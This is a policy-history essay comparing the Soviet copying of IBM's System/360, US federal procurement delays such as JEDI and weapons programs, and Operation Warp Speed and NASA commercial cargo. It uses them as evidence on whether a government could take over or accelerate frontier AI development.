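In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn recommended the architecture of IBM's 360, meaning the instructions and data formats that programs rely on. The commission wanted Soviet machines to run software that IBM and its customers had already written. Researchers at the Institute of Applied Mathematics had also found that programs for the 360 used one-third to two-thirds less memory than similar programs for the BESM-6. A decree of December 30, 1967, made the project official. The idea was probably older, since Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior Academy official had leaked a decision to imitate the 360 about ten years earlier.

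Participants and historians disagree about how much opposition there was. Przhiyalkovsky remembers near-unanimous support in January 1967 and no rival proposals. Bodrova and Kalinov found many competing recommendations in the archives, including concentrating on Soviet designs and buying foreign licenses. In *How IBM Won* (2025), they conclude that the leadership ignored leading scientists' alternatives and that departmental interests strongly influenced the choice. Przhiyalkovsky and Levin both built their careers on the project, so the archives are better evidence that there was a dispute, though the archives cannot show that the rejected plans would have worked.

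In 1969, Bashir Rameev, who had designed the Ural machines and now ran Ryad's software work, argued for switching to Britain's System 4 or a similar German machine. Both descended from an American design that closely resembled the 360. Mikhail Sulim, a deputy minister, backed him because the European manufacturers were willing to help and their computers were easier to get. The mathematician Mikhail Shura-Bura and the chief designer, Sergei Krutovskikh, replied that IBM had better software and that a change would waste work already done. Shura-Bura and Krutovskikh won that December, and Rameev and Sulim left the project. Levin considers the quarrel unimportant because the machines were so alike, but Rameev's proposal offered the designers badly needed help from engineers who had built such a computer before.

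### Seven years behind

The Soviet Union brought Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland into its Ryad computer project, which became the Unified System of Electronic Computers (ES EVM). Officials said the project employed 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 other workers at 70 plants.

Most of the production dates below come from the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980). The pairings with IBM models are approximate.

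| Soviet-bloc model | Production began | Nearest IBM model | IBM's first deliveries | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1020 | 1972 | 360/30 | 1965 | 7 |
| ES-1030 | 1973 or 1974 | 360/40 | 1965 | 8 or 9 |
| ES-1040 (East Germany) | 1974 | 360/50 | 1965 | 9 |
| ES-1050 | 1976 (estimate) | 360/65 | 1965 | 11 |
| ES-1035, ES-1055 | 1978 (estimate), 1979 | System/370 | 1971 | 7 or 8 |

The larger machines came latest and were the least reliable. The CIA had reports of ES-1050s that barely ran, or did not run at all, for long periods after installation. The ES-1040 was somewhat faster than the IBM model it resembled, so its nine-year lag slightly overstates how far behind it was.

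The CIA judged the Soviet bloc to be about seven years behind the West in computing in the mid-1970s. It forecast that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a lag of about 15 years.

### What copying gained

Defenders of the decision point mainly to software. Dorodnitsyn told officials in 1969 that the Soviet stock of programs was at about the American level of 1960. IBM and its customers had spent billions of dollars and tens of thousands of working years on their software, and much of it was available to anyone who bought a machine or read the manuals. Levin adds that nobody in the Soviet Union was seriously trying to write a comparable operating system, so a Soviet architecture would have had little software to run at first.

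The plan partly worked. An East German ES-1040 loaded an unmodified IBM operating system and ran programs without trouble, although Hungarian engineers failed to run a 360 program on an ES-1020. Soviet users got disk drives and Cyrillic printers as standard equipment for the first time. Print runs for programming textbooks rose from 10,000 copies to as many as 100,000. In *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers*, Davis and Goodman (1978) call the ES computers backward by Western and Japanese standards but important technologically, economically and politically.

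Copying IBM did not save as much time as its supporters had hoped. Goodman and the CIA both say that adapting IBM's operating systems took about as long as IBM had needed to write them. Soviet circuits ran at different speeds from IBM's, so engineers had to rewrite the lowest layer of software for each model. Young programmers found the work tedious, and some computer operators needed English dictionaries to understand the machines' messages.

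### Fixed and moving targets

Copying an older American design was less of a handicap for the bomb than for computing. The Soviet copy of the 1945 bomb, finished in 1949, could still destroy a city, even though the Americans had improved their own bombs by then. In computing, the standard to match kept rising. When the first Soviet copy of IBM's System/360 went into production in 1972, IBM was already selling System/370.

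A copier's lag is the time spent waiting to see whether a computer succeeds plus the time spent copying it. IBM delivered the first System/360 computers in 1965, Soviet leaders approved the copy at the end of 1967, and production started in 1972. The Soviets therefore waited two to three years and spent more than four copying, for a total lag of about seven years. If the next generation takes just as long, the lag stays at about seven years, so the copier can catch up only by working faster each time or by no longer waiting.

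But copying does not require a seven-year lag. The American company RCA also adopted the 360's architecture and had a machine on the market in late 1965. Goodman considers Japanese companies the most successful of IBM's imitators. The Soviet lag had also grown before the decision to copy, from two years with the MESM to six with transistor machines, so copying did not put Soviet designers behind, though it may have made it harder for them to get ahead of IBM.

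The Soviet nuclear program also kept up as weapons technology changed, so the Soviet state was not bound to fall behind whenever a technology kept changing. The United States tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1955, a shorter delay than with the first atomic bomb.

### Customers, chips and embargoes

Soviet computer plants had little incentive to make useful computers. Goodman explains that a plant's most important target might be the number of processors it made, with storage devices and printers coming second. Planners assigned plants their customers, who could not switch suppliers. Repairs that took hours or days in the United States could take a year in the Soviet Union. An agricultural institute in Uzbekistan ran its ES-1020 for three hours a day instead of the required fifteen, in a room without air conditioning, where it kept overheating.

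The military, the secret police and the Communist Party did not put up with such poor service, and Goodman says they generally got what they wanted. This is good evidence that incentives mattered, because the same economy could serve customers who had the power to punish suppliers, as all of the bomb project's customers did.

Military influence also had drawbacks. In 1969 the Unified System's designers gave Defense Ministry inspectors control over the final stages of development. Przhiyalkovsky thinks this made the computers more reliable but also heavier, more expensive and slower to develop. The ministry bought at most a fifth of them, so civilian customers paid for military standards they mostly did not need.

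The effect of competition is harder to assess. The Soviet Union had many rival computer designers in the 1960s, but customers could not choose among them, so the rivalry produced incompatible machines without driving out the bad ones. The Unified System fixed much of the incompatibility by merging the designers' efforts, but it did not give users any more power over manufacturers.

Poor components explain much of the lag. The CIA estimated that the techniques used to make the main Soviet chips were five to seven years behind American practice, about the same as the lag in finished computers. Przhiyalkovsky points to the Polish ES-1032, which outperformed Soviet models with the same architecture, and he thinks only better components can explain it. The closest Soviet equivalent, the ES-1033, was slightly faster but came two years later, used nearly twice as much power and took up 50% more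 space. Engineering may account for some of these differences. In the 1980s a chip shortage stopped several planned models, and Przhiyalkovsky says the gap with IBM grew as a result.

Western export controls made it harder to obtain computers and chips, but they did little to protect IBM's design. According to the CIA, Soviet engineers learned more from IBM's public and proprietary documents than from studying its hardware. Goodman saw no effective way to withhold the software. The Soviet government also limited its own access by restricting its specialists' travel, and licensing talks with British and German companies failed partly because it did not provide the foreign currency. The bomb project had obtained the American design despite much stricter secrecy.

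### Why the bomb program succeeded

Stalin was willing to move almost any resource in the country to get a bomb, and no Soviet leader did the same for computers. The government had promised an extra 68 million rubles for construction in 1969 and 1970 to one of the ministries that made computers, but by September 1969 Gosplan had allocated only 12 million. Goodman suggests that priority projects succeeded partly because they stood outside the normal economy, and the party could not give everything that kind of attention.

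The bomb also needed to work for only one customer, and a test would show whether it did. Computers had to work for thousands of organizations with different needs, and each organization needed software, spare parts and trained staff. Officials could count finished machines much more easily than they could tell whether anyone was doing useful work with them. The record is clearest for general-purpose computing, because much of what the Soviet military built was secret and Goodman could not say how good it was.

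A state is therefore most likely to succeed when it has one urgent goal, can tell whether it has met it, and can take what it needs from the rest of the economy. Copying a design that someone else has already tested also saves time. An American takeover of frontier AI would lack that advantage, because the leading developers are American and there is no better foreign system to copy.

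## Why does the US government buy software and computing slowly, and can it exempt itself?

Unlike Soviet planners, who assigned each computer plant its customers, American agencies choose among competing companies. Much of the delay in federal buying comes from rules meant to keep that choice fair and the spending under Congress's control. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys more than any other agency, and auditors follow its delays closely.

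### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the Air Force wants to buy $60 million of software for planning missions with the Army and Navy. Such a purchase would usually have started with the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), which the Pentagon ordered an end to in 2025. Under JCIDS, the services reviewed each other's plans before a program could begin. The review was meant to keep them from buying equipment that would not work together. At Fallujah in 2004, for example, Army units used radios while the Marines fighting alongside them mostly used internet chat.

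Mansouri, McGrath and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Report on Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS)* that preparing and approving the system's two main documents took 852 days on average. They modeled the figure from 20 classified Navy documents whose contents they could not see, so they could not tell whether complicated projects explained the long waits. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that none of the documents it selected finished review within the 103 days that official guidance allowed.

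The Air Force then needs money. Most new ideas take about two years to go from proposal to available budget, according to rebuilding.tech's *Streamlining Defense Procurement to Bridge the Valley of Death*. Each idea competes with others inside the Pentagon, and Congress makes the final decision. Programs also have to secure long-term funding before military leaders fully understand what they need, according to Legis1's summary of GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). Officials then have a reason to spend the money quickly, so that nobody moves it to another program.

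The Air Force then publishes a solicitation, companies submit bids, and officials compare them and negotiate. The competition rules protect taxpayers from favoritism and inflated prices, and they give small businesses a chance. According to GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024), the median time from solicitation to signature for contracts of $50 million or more rose from 185 days in fiscal 2019 to 255 in fiscal 2022. For contracts between $250,000 and $50 million, it fell from 36 days to 29. These figures exclude the planning before a solicitation.

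A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which usually freezes the contract while GAO decides whether the agency followed the rules. The law gives GAO 100 days, and GAO (2025) met that limit in every case in fiscal 2025. Companies filed 1,688 cases that year, according to Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025), and GAO upheld 53. But protesters won some relief about half the time, usually because the agency agreed to fix something before GAO ruled.

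Congress nevertheless put a "loser pays" rule for some failed protests into the 2026 defense act. Three lawyers from Covington & Burling argue in Washington Technology's *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025) that the figures show no wave of frivolous cases. Lawyers who handle contract disputes have an interest in saying so, but the figures support them.

Before anyone can use the software on a military network, an official has to accept the security risk in writing, which is called an authorization to operate. This protects the network from intruders who might exploit a badly built program. Common estimates of how long authorization takes run from six months to more than a year, but they come mostly from vendors and officials, not from systematic measurement. The company can deliver a working system, often in stages, only after it has the authorization.

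If the steps ran one after another, the review (852 days), budget (730), competition (255) and protest (100) would take a little over five years before the security decision. Many purchases are faster because steps overlap, most contracts draw no protest, and some software qualifies for a shorter review. The sum also mixes averages, a median and a legal maximum. Even so, it shows that protests, which contractors and officials argue about most, account for only a small part of the delay in an ordinary purchase.

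### JEDI, the cloud contract that took five years

In September 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan ordered the Pentagon to move faster to cloud computing, which means renting computing power and storage in a company's data centers. This led to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a plan to buy up to $10 billion of cloud services from a single company over up to ten years. CSIS's *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI* dates the request for bids to July 2018. Officials meant to pick a winner that year, but complaints about the process pushed the decision into 2019, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Department of Defense Cancels the Controversial $10B JEDI Cloud Contract*.

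Oracle led the complaints, objecting to the choice of a single supplier and to requirements it said favored Amazon. GAO rejected its protest in November 2018. The Court of Federal Claims, which has no 100-day limit for deciding contract disputes, ruled against it in July 2019. After President Trump said he had heard complaints about the program, the new defense secretary, Mark Esper, delayed the award to review it. Microsoft won the contract in October 2019.

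Amazon sued the next month, claiming that it had lost the contract because Trump was hostile to its founder, Jeff Bezos. In February 2020 a judge stopped the work because she thought Amazon would probably prove that officials had misjudged part of Microsoft's bid. The Pentagon reevaluated the bids and chose Microsoft again in September. In April 2021 the court refused to dismiss Amazon's case, so the claim about Trump could go forward. The Pentagon canceled JEDI just over two months later, on July 6, as the law firm PilieroMazza points out.

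Officials blamed changing technology, and the Pentagon said in a statement quoted by Nix and Capaccio (2021) that the long-delayed contract no longer met its needs. Microsoft, however, said the Pentagon had to choose between a legal fight that could last years and another way forward, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DoD ends $10 billion deal with Microsoft for new cloud contract*. The military still lacked the services it had set out to buy. In its announcement, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *DoD cancels JEDI Cloud contract*, the Pentagon admitted that it had unmet cloud needs at all three levels of classification.

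The replacement, the Joint Warfighter Cloud Capability (JWCC), divided the work among several companies. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, the Pentagon at first thought only Microsoft and Amazon could do the work, but it agreed to consider other large American providers. In December 2022 it signed contracts worth up to $9 billion in total with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which compete for individual orders.

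The Pentagon took five years and three months to get from Shanahan's order to the JWCC contracts. It spent about 10 months preparing the solicitation, 15 choosing Microsoft, 20 in the dispute that followed and 17 arranging the replacement. Amazon's lawsuit therefore took up only about a third of that time. The Pentagon also made a lawsuit more likely by offering a decade of work to one winner, which gave every loser a strong reason to challenge the award.

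The CIA did much better with a similar purchase. It chose Amazon for a cloud contract worth up to $600 million in early 2013, IBM protested, and a court upheld the choice that October. The system was running in 2014.

### Twelve years for a weapon

With JEDI, the Pentagon was trying to buy a service that companies already sold. The delays are longer when it pays for something new. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the average time from a major weapons program's official start to "initial operational capability" has risen to just over 12 years. A program reaches that stage when some military units have the system and can operate and maintain it.

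That figure seems to describe programs that are still under way. The 43 programs that had reached the milestone took an average of 132 months, or 11 years, while the 17 that had not reached it were expected to take 149 months. The average for all 60 is about 137 months, or 11.4 years. Another 15 programs had no date or a classified one, in some cases because long delays had made the old date useless. The true average is therefore probably higher.

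Most of these programs build ships, aircraft, missiles or satellites, so they are a poor guide to how fast the government could train an AI model. Software programs are a closer match. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) covers 24 Pentagon business systems for tasks such as payroll, health records and logistics. Seven had slipped by 3 to 48 months since January 2023, with a median delay of 15 months. Twelve had increased in cost, by a median of $173.5 million.

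GAO collected these answers with a questionnaire, so they depend on the candor of the people running the programs. The answers also show only how far schedules slipped, and a program with a very slow schedule can still be on time. But 17 of the 24 programs reported no new delay, which is a better record than the Pentagon is known for.

One of the worst cases is OCX, the ground system meant to control newer GPS satellites. In late 2025, after 13 years of development and more than $7 billion, the Air Force's head of acquisition recommended canceling it. GAO had warned in 2019 that the program was not acting on user feedback and that its list of unsolved problems was growing.

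GAO traces such failures to the Pentagon's habit of fixing a system's requirements, cost and schedule before design begins, and then judging managers by how closely they stick to the plan. Successful companies, like frontier AI developers, release a basic version early and use feedback from users to improve the next one. A government that held AI developers to fixed requirements could do more damage than one that was merely slow to sign contracts.

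### Building a supercomputer

The Energy Department buys some of the world's fastest computers for its national laboratories, so its purchases are more directly comparable to those of AI companies. Its first three exascale machines, which can each perform a billion billion operations a second, took three to nine years to get from contract to the test that proved their speed.

| Computer | Clock starts | Clock stops | Months |
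|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | Contract, May 2019 | Exascale test, May 2022 | 36 |
| El Capitan, Livermore | Contract, August 2019 | Exascale test, November 2024 | 63 |
| Aurora, Argonne | Contract, April 2015 | Exascale test, May 2024 | 109 |
| Colossus, xAI | Start of work, about May 2024 | Online, September 2024 | 4 |

Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus, a computer cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, to train its Grok models. Musk said in a post quoted by Fortune (2024) that building it took 122 days from start to finish. The cluster opened with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Lockwood, citing Nvidia, writes that training began 19 days after the first rack of equipment arrived.

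The table exaggerates the government's disadvantage. xAI bought chips that Nvidia had been selling since 2022 and installed them in an existing factory building. The Energy Department, by contrast, signed its contracts before the chips existed, partly to help manufacturers develop them. AMD launched Frontier's main processors in November 2021, two and a half years after the contract. Intel canceled the processor planned for the original Aurora, and the department changed the order to a much more powerful machine.

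Colossus was also built unusually fast for a private project. Berg and Ho write that 16 months would normally be considered very impressive for a similar project. It is therefore fairer to compare 16 months or more for a company with about three years for Frontier, much of which was spent waiting for new chips.

The chips don't explain all of the government's delay. Frontier's cabinets arrived in the second half of 2021, but the machine didn't pass its test until May 2022 or open fully to researchers until April 2023. Procurement rules probably had little to do with this, since its engineers were working with new processors and a new network at enormous scale. In October 2025 the department and AMD announced Lux, a smaller AI computer at Oak Ridge that they planned to have running in about six months. That schedule suggests the department's leaders also thought the old pace was avoidable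 when they could order hardware that was already available.

### Ways around the rules

The Pentagon's broadest exemption from contracting rules is the other transaction agreement. It is not legally a procurement contract, so most federal purchasing rules, including many on competition and accounting, do not apply to it. Congress gave NASA the power to make these agreements in 1958 and later gave the Pentagon its own versions for research and prototypes. If a company wins a prototype agreement in a competition and the prototype works, the Pentagon can order production without another competition. The Pentagon used such an agreement in June 2025 to hire OpenAI for up to $200 million, and Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 vaccine program, also relied on them. These agreements can save months of contracting, but Congress still has to provide the money, and software still needs a security authorization.

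The Pentagon has a faster route for buying weapons, called the middle tier of acquisition, which skips the JCIDS review and is supposed to produce a prototype or a usable system within five years. The route removes reviews but not the engineering work, so its results depend on how mature the technology is at the start. The F-15EX fighter began with mature technology and reached full production in under five years. But GAO found that 18 of the 40 large programs that entered the route between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, and many of them struggled to produce anything the military could use.

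The faster route may cause problems later. Only 4 of 19 middle-tier programs told GAO that they had completed or planned key cybersecurity assessments before moving on to their next phase. Some planned other security tests for later, when flaws are harder to fix.

The best measured gain comes from US Special Operations Command, which uses its own shorter requirements review. Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2024) examined 15 of the command's documents and found that approval took 85 days on average, about a quarter of the 336 days for a sample of Navy documents in the ordinary process. However, the two sets of documents may not have covered equally complicated requests. The center's researchers also recommended the shorter review for all but the largest programs, and a national AI project would be among the largest.

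### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to prefer a special pathway for software that lets programs deliver in small steps and change requirements as they go. President Trump ordered a wider overhaul in April. In November the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gave new "portfolio acquisition executives" authority over groups of related programs, including the power to move money between them and change a system's features to save time.

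Hegseth aims to "increase acquisition risk to decrease operational risk", according to a quote published by the law firm Steptoe. He said the Pentagon would accept a system that did 85 percent of what it wanted and improve it later. The reforms also reduce oversight of contractors' prices, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes*, so taxpayers may pay more for the same thing.

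The early results are small. Three of the programs GAO surveyed for its 2026 assessment were using the software pathway, up from none a year before, while 48 others used modern software methods under older rules. GAO finished most of its work within months of the November strategy, which was too soon to judge it. Programs that began years ago will also keep the average delivery time high for a while.

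The government was also losing the people who have to carry out the reforms, and shorter procedures save less time if there are too few people to run them. Between January and June 2025, more than 48,000 Pentagon employees, 6.3 percent of its workforce, were approved to resign under a government-wide offer. Of 48 weapons programs that GAO asked about staffing, 37 reported cuts. One reported that it takes eight months to a year to hire someone from outside government, get their clearances and train them enough to be useful.

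### Can a crash program stay exempt?

The Manhattan Project suggests that a sufficiently important project can escape these rules. Its director, General Leslie Groves, faced few reviews and left much of the buying to contractors such as DuPont. A government that took charge of AI could likewise let developers keep their own purchasing departments, so they would not need a federal competition for every order of chips. However, the Pentagon does review how its large contractors spend money when it reimburses their costs.

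A cloud contract from 2018 shows how an exemption can fail. The Pentagon had used an other transaction agreement to hire REAN Cloud, a small company that worked with Amazon's cloud, for a small prototype. Few companies paid attention to the deal at that stage. In February 2018 the Pentagon announced a follow-on agreement worth up to $950 million, without a new competition. Rivals complained, and Oracle protested to GAO that month. The Pentagon cut the limit to $65 million in early March, but Oracle's protest went ahead, and in May GAO ruled that the Pentagon had not met the legal conditions for skipping the competition.

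Congress also protects its own role in the budget process. In 2024 a commission created by Congress proposed replacing the Pentagon's whole budget process. Federal News Network's *Tailor DoD's budget process to the national security imperatives the times demand* reports that the legislators who control defense spending warned the Pentagon not to change the structure of its budget without consulting them. A defense secretary can abolish an internal review such as JCIDS with a memo, but cannot use one to remove the two-year wait for new money or a company's right to sue.

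On this evidence, exemptions hold up best for small purchases, mature technology and secret wartime programs. A peacetime AI project would be huge and public, and its technology would still be developing, so it would probably need an act of Congress that provided money for several years and limited bid protests. Merging the leading developers would bring the rivals most likely to sue over a contract to build frontier models into the project, but chipmakers, builders and cloud companies would still compete for its orders.

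## Can a government speed up a technology without owning it?

Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, was large and public, but it escaped most of the rules that slow federal buying. Congress had already approved emergency money, and officials committed about two-thirds of the program's 2020 vaccine spending through other transaction agreements. The government did not buy or merge any vaccine companies. The companies kept their own scientists and ran their own research, while the government paid many of their costs, promised to buy their vaccines and helped them get supplies. The program is therefore a good test of how much a government can speed up a technology with the lighter forms of control.

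### From genetic sequence to vaccine in eleven months

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020. The Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services launched Operation Warp Speed on May 15, and the Food and Drug Administration authorized the first vaccine, from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, on December 11. A new vaccine usually takes ten years or more, according to D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*. BioCentury points out that nobody had before taken a vaccine against a new pathogen from discovery to approval in under four years.

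Most official accounts put the program's budget at $18 billion, but two officials who worked on it estimated that it spent $26 billion to $30 billion. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) found that the two departments had committed at least $20 billion by March 2021. Economists had forecast that the pandemic would cost the United States about $26 billion a day in deaths, illness and lost output, so by most of these estimates the program could pay for itself by ending the pandemic one day sooner.

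### Several technologies at once

Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at GlaxoSmithKline, ran the science for Operation Warp Speed, and General Gustave Perna ran operations. *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* (Slaoui and Hepburn, 2020) describes a plan to develop eight vaccines in parallel, two using each of four technologies. Each candidate had to have promising early data and a realistic chance of entering a large trial between July and November 2020. Its maker also had to show that it could produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

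The program ended up with six vaccine candidates based on three technologies. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry genetic instructions that make human cells produce the virus's "spike" protein, which trains the immune system. Viral-vector vaccines deliver the instructions inside a harmless virus, and protein vaccines contain the spike protein itself.

| Company | Technology | Development money from Warp Speed | FDA authorization |
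|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | No | December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | Yes | December 2020 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | Yes | February 2021 |
| Novavax | Protein | Yes | July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | Yes | Never |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | Yes | Never |

A government that backs several vaccines is more likely to get one that works if they use different technologies. Suppose four candidates each have a 28.8 percent chance of success. If their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − (1 − 0.288)⁴, or about 74 percent. But in the estimates that D'Souza and colleagues use, three of the four candidates most likely to succeed relied on the same method, inactivated virus, and all three would fail if that method did not work against the coronavirus. This cuts the chance of at least one success to 63.1 percent.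 Replacing one of the three with an mRNA vaccine raises it to 65.8 percent, even though the mRNA vaccine has only a 21.6 percent chance of success.

By the same estimates, even the best six of twenty candidates had about a one-in-four chance of all failing, so Warp Speed's success was partly luck.

### Taking over the financial risk

Vaccine companies normally move slowly because most candidates fail and each stage of development costs more than the last. Warp Speed took over much of that risk. It paid companies' research and factory costs whether or not the vaccine worked, which economists call push funding. It also ordered doses in advance and paid for them only if the FDA authorized the vaccine, which they call pull funding.

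D'Souza and colleagues explain the difference with an example. One company has a 50 percent chance of success and another has 10 percent, and each needs to spend $1 billion. The first will invest for a reward of $2 billion, but the second needs $10 billion. A government that has to offer both the same reward can expect to pay $10 billion × (0.5 + 0.1), or $6 billion. Push funding, which covers both companies' costs directly, takes only $2 billion. It is therefore a cheaper way to back projects that are unlikely to succeed, but it gives companies less reason to finish and may tempt them to overstate their costs.

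The money let companies do several expensive things at once. A company usually waits for approval before building a large factory. By January 2021, five of the six Warp Speed companies had started commercial-scale manufacturing, although the FDA had authorized only two vaccines. The government accepted losing money on any vaccine that failed so that the first doses of any that worked would be ready to ship. By one estimate, gaining three months by building early was worth $390 billion to the United States alone.

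Clinical trials overlapped too. Companies usually test a vaccine on a few dozen people, study the results, and then move to larger groups. One company told GAO that it took three weeks to review its second-phase data and start moving to the final phase, instead of the usual six months (*Operation Warp Speed*, 2021). Every company that had begun a final-phase trial by January 2021 did so before finishing its first phase.

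In *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*, Simunaci quotes Slaoui as saying that his team had worked out which steps it could speed up and which it should not. The final trials still enrolled tens of thousands of volunteers. But the FDA authorized the first two vaccines with a median of about two months of safety data after the second dose, whereas a full license usually requires at least six months. Regulators accepted a little more uncertainty to move faster, although most vaccine side effects appear within six weeks.

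Officials also dealt with shortages. By December 2020 they had put priority ratings on 18 of the vaccine companies' supply contracts. Army engineers oversaw factory expansions, and the State Department sped up visas for technicians who could install foreign machinery. The Defense Department was asked to lend 16 quality-control staff to two plants until the plants could hire their own.

### What was already there

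Much of the work on the vaccines was done before Warp Speed began in May 2020, so D'Souza and colleagues give the program too much credit when they say it cut development from ten years to ten months. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who supported Warp Speed, writes in Marginal Revolution's *What Operation Warp Speed Did, Didn't and Can't Do* (2022) that it produced no scientific discoveries. Researchers had spent decades on mRNA, with money from governments, universities and private investors. Publicly funded scientists had also studied other coronaviruses and learned how to stabilize the proteins used in vaccines. Moderna had already given its vaccine to the first volunteer in March 2020.

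An earlier crash program suggests how much this groundwork matters. During the Second World War, a military commission developed the first licensed American flu vaccine in under two years, building on research from the 1930s. Similar efforts against anthrax and other diseases that were poorly understood failed.

Pfizer is the best evidence of what the development money achieved, because it turned the money down. In CSIS's *Book Event*, Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, says he wanted to keep the company out of politics and protect its scientists from the bureaucracy that would come with government money, such as meetings and committees to discuss every detail. Pfizer risked about $2 billion of its own money, and the FDA authorized its vaccine a week before Moderna's.

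But Pfizer did have government help. In July 2020 it accepted an advance order worth nearly $2 billion, payable only if the vaccine succeeded, and BioNTech later took up to €375 million from the German government. Pfizer also benefited from the FDA's fast reviews, which Bourla says took days or hours instead of months. Moderna, a much smaller company that had never brought a product to market, would have struggled to pay for a large trial and new factories by itself.

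So the development money probably did little to speed up the first authorization, which Pfizer would have reached anyway. It did more to help companies that could not have raised the money quickly, and to increase the number of doses available once the FDA had authorized them. It also protected against the failure of Pfizer's vaccine, which was worthwhile even though the protection wasn't needed.

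### Where it fell short

Warp Speed did much better at developing vaccines than at making them. Slaoui had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, about ten times the actual number. By January 31, 2021, companies had released 63.7 million. Manufacturers waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that, before the pandemic, had usually shipped within a week.

Pfizer halved its 2020 target of 100 million doses, partly because of problems with raw materials, its partner's chief executive said in a report carried by amNewYork. Companies that had worked with the government on research got priority access to the same materials, according to Fortune (2020), and Pfizer eventually asked for similar help. Pfizer's independence also left officials less informed. Michigan Public (2021) reports that the company's first contract required little reporting about delays, so the government did not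 know how many doses to expect. Pfizer disputes this and says it was fully transparent.

American production of Covid-19 vaccines grew quickly in early 2021 and then stalled. The United States had supplied more than 250 million doses by the end of April, but the European Union overtook its cumulative output in May and India did so in June. Bown (2022), in *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act*, suggests that priority ratings may have made shortages worse. Suppliers could not charge more for rated orders, which gave them less reason to expand. The government paid some suppliers to add capacity, but Bown thinks it may have needed to subsidize more.

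The worst manufacturing failure was at a Baltimore plant owned by Emergent BioSolutions. The government awarded the company a $628 million contract in May 2020, a month after federal inspectors found poor training and weak protection against contamination there. Emergent later contaminated batches of the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines, according to *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022). Before an FDA visit in February 2021, employees removed tags that marked containers with possible quality problems.

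The subcommittee's *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) puts the total loss at more than 525 million doses. Robert Kadlec, a senior health official who helped design Warp Speed, told investigators that nobody had informed him of the April findings before the award. The losses probably did more harm abroad than in the United States, which had Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines. But they show that a government that pays for factories early will also pay for some bad ones, and that officials in a hurry can miss warnings from their own inspectors.

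Similar methods produced mixed results for COVID-19 drugs and tests, which had smaller budgets and looser management. Officials paid companies to make antibody treatments before trials had finished, but the treatments soon became less effective as the virus evolved. The vaccine program did not last. Slaoui left in February 2021, the special arrangements faded, and the government was slow to coordinate vaccines against new variants. D'Souza and colleagues think this is typical, because agencies and companies tolerate exceptions to their normal rules only during an emergency.

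### Cargo for the space station

NASA's commercial cargo program used fixed payments to get new rockets and spacecraft developed when there was no emergency. In 2006 the agency needed a way to supply the International Space Station after the Space Shuttle retired. It described the service it wanted and agreed to pay SpaceX up to $278 million (later $396 million) in fixed amounts as the company reached set milestones. In a traditional program, NASA would have specified the design and reimbursed the contractor's costs. SpaceX owned the Falcon 9 rocket and the Dragon capsule, had to raise the rest of the money, and could sell launches to other customers.

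NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) compared the cost of Falcon 9 with estimates from the agency's standard cost model, which draws on more than 130 earlier space projects. The model predicted about $4 billion for a traditional program and $1.7 billion for a more commercial one. SpaceX had spent about $300 million on Falcon 9, plus $90 million on the smaller Falcon 1, some of which helped with the larger rocket. NASA verified SpaceX's figures but said it was hard to tell why the difference was so large. The model could not separate the effect of the contract from that of an unusually cheap company.

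The comparison also does not measure speed. SpaceX had planned to finish its demonstration flights in 2009, but Dragon did not reach the station until May 2012. Fixed payments spared NASA most of the cost of the delay but did not prevent it. NASA's other original partner, Rocketplane Kistler, could not raise enough private money and missed its milestones. NASA ended that agreement in 2007, after paying the company only about $32 million. The replacement NASA chose, Orbital Sciences, delivered its first cargo in 2013.

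NASA took on less of the financial risk than Warp Speed did, because its partners had to put in large sums of their own. But it gave them contracts that investors could value. In December 2008, before Falcon 9 had flown, NASA awarded SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract for 12 deliveries. SpaceX was then close to running out of money, so without NASA there might have been no Falcon 9 to compare with the model.

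### Which parts would help AI?

The leading AI developers are more like Pfizer than Moderna because they can raise enormous sums themselves. They also already do much of what Warp Speed paid vaccine companies to do. Several rivals work in parallel, and they order chips and build data centers before they know how good the next model will be. More government money would speed them up only if they couldn't raise as much as they could usefully spend. Otherwise, it would mostly replace private money.

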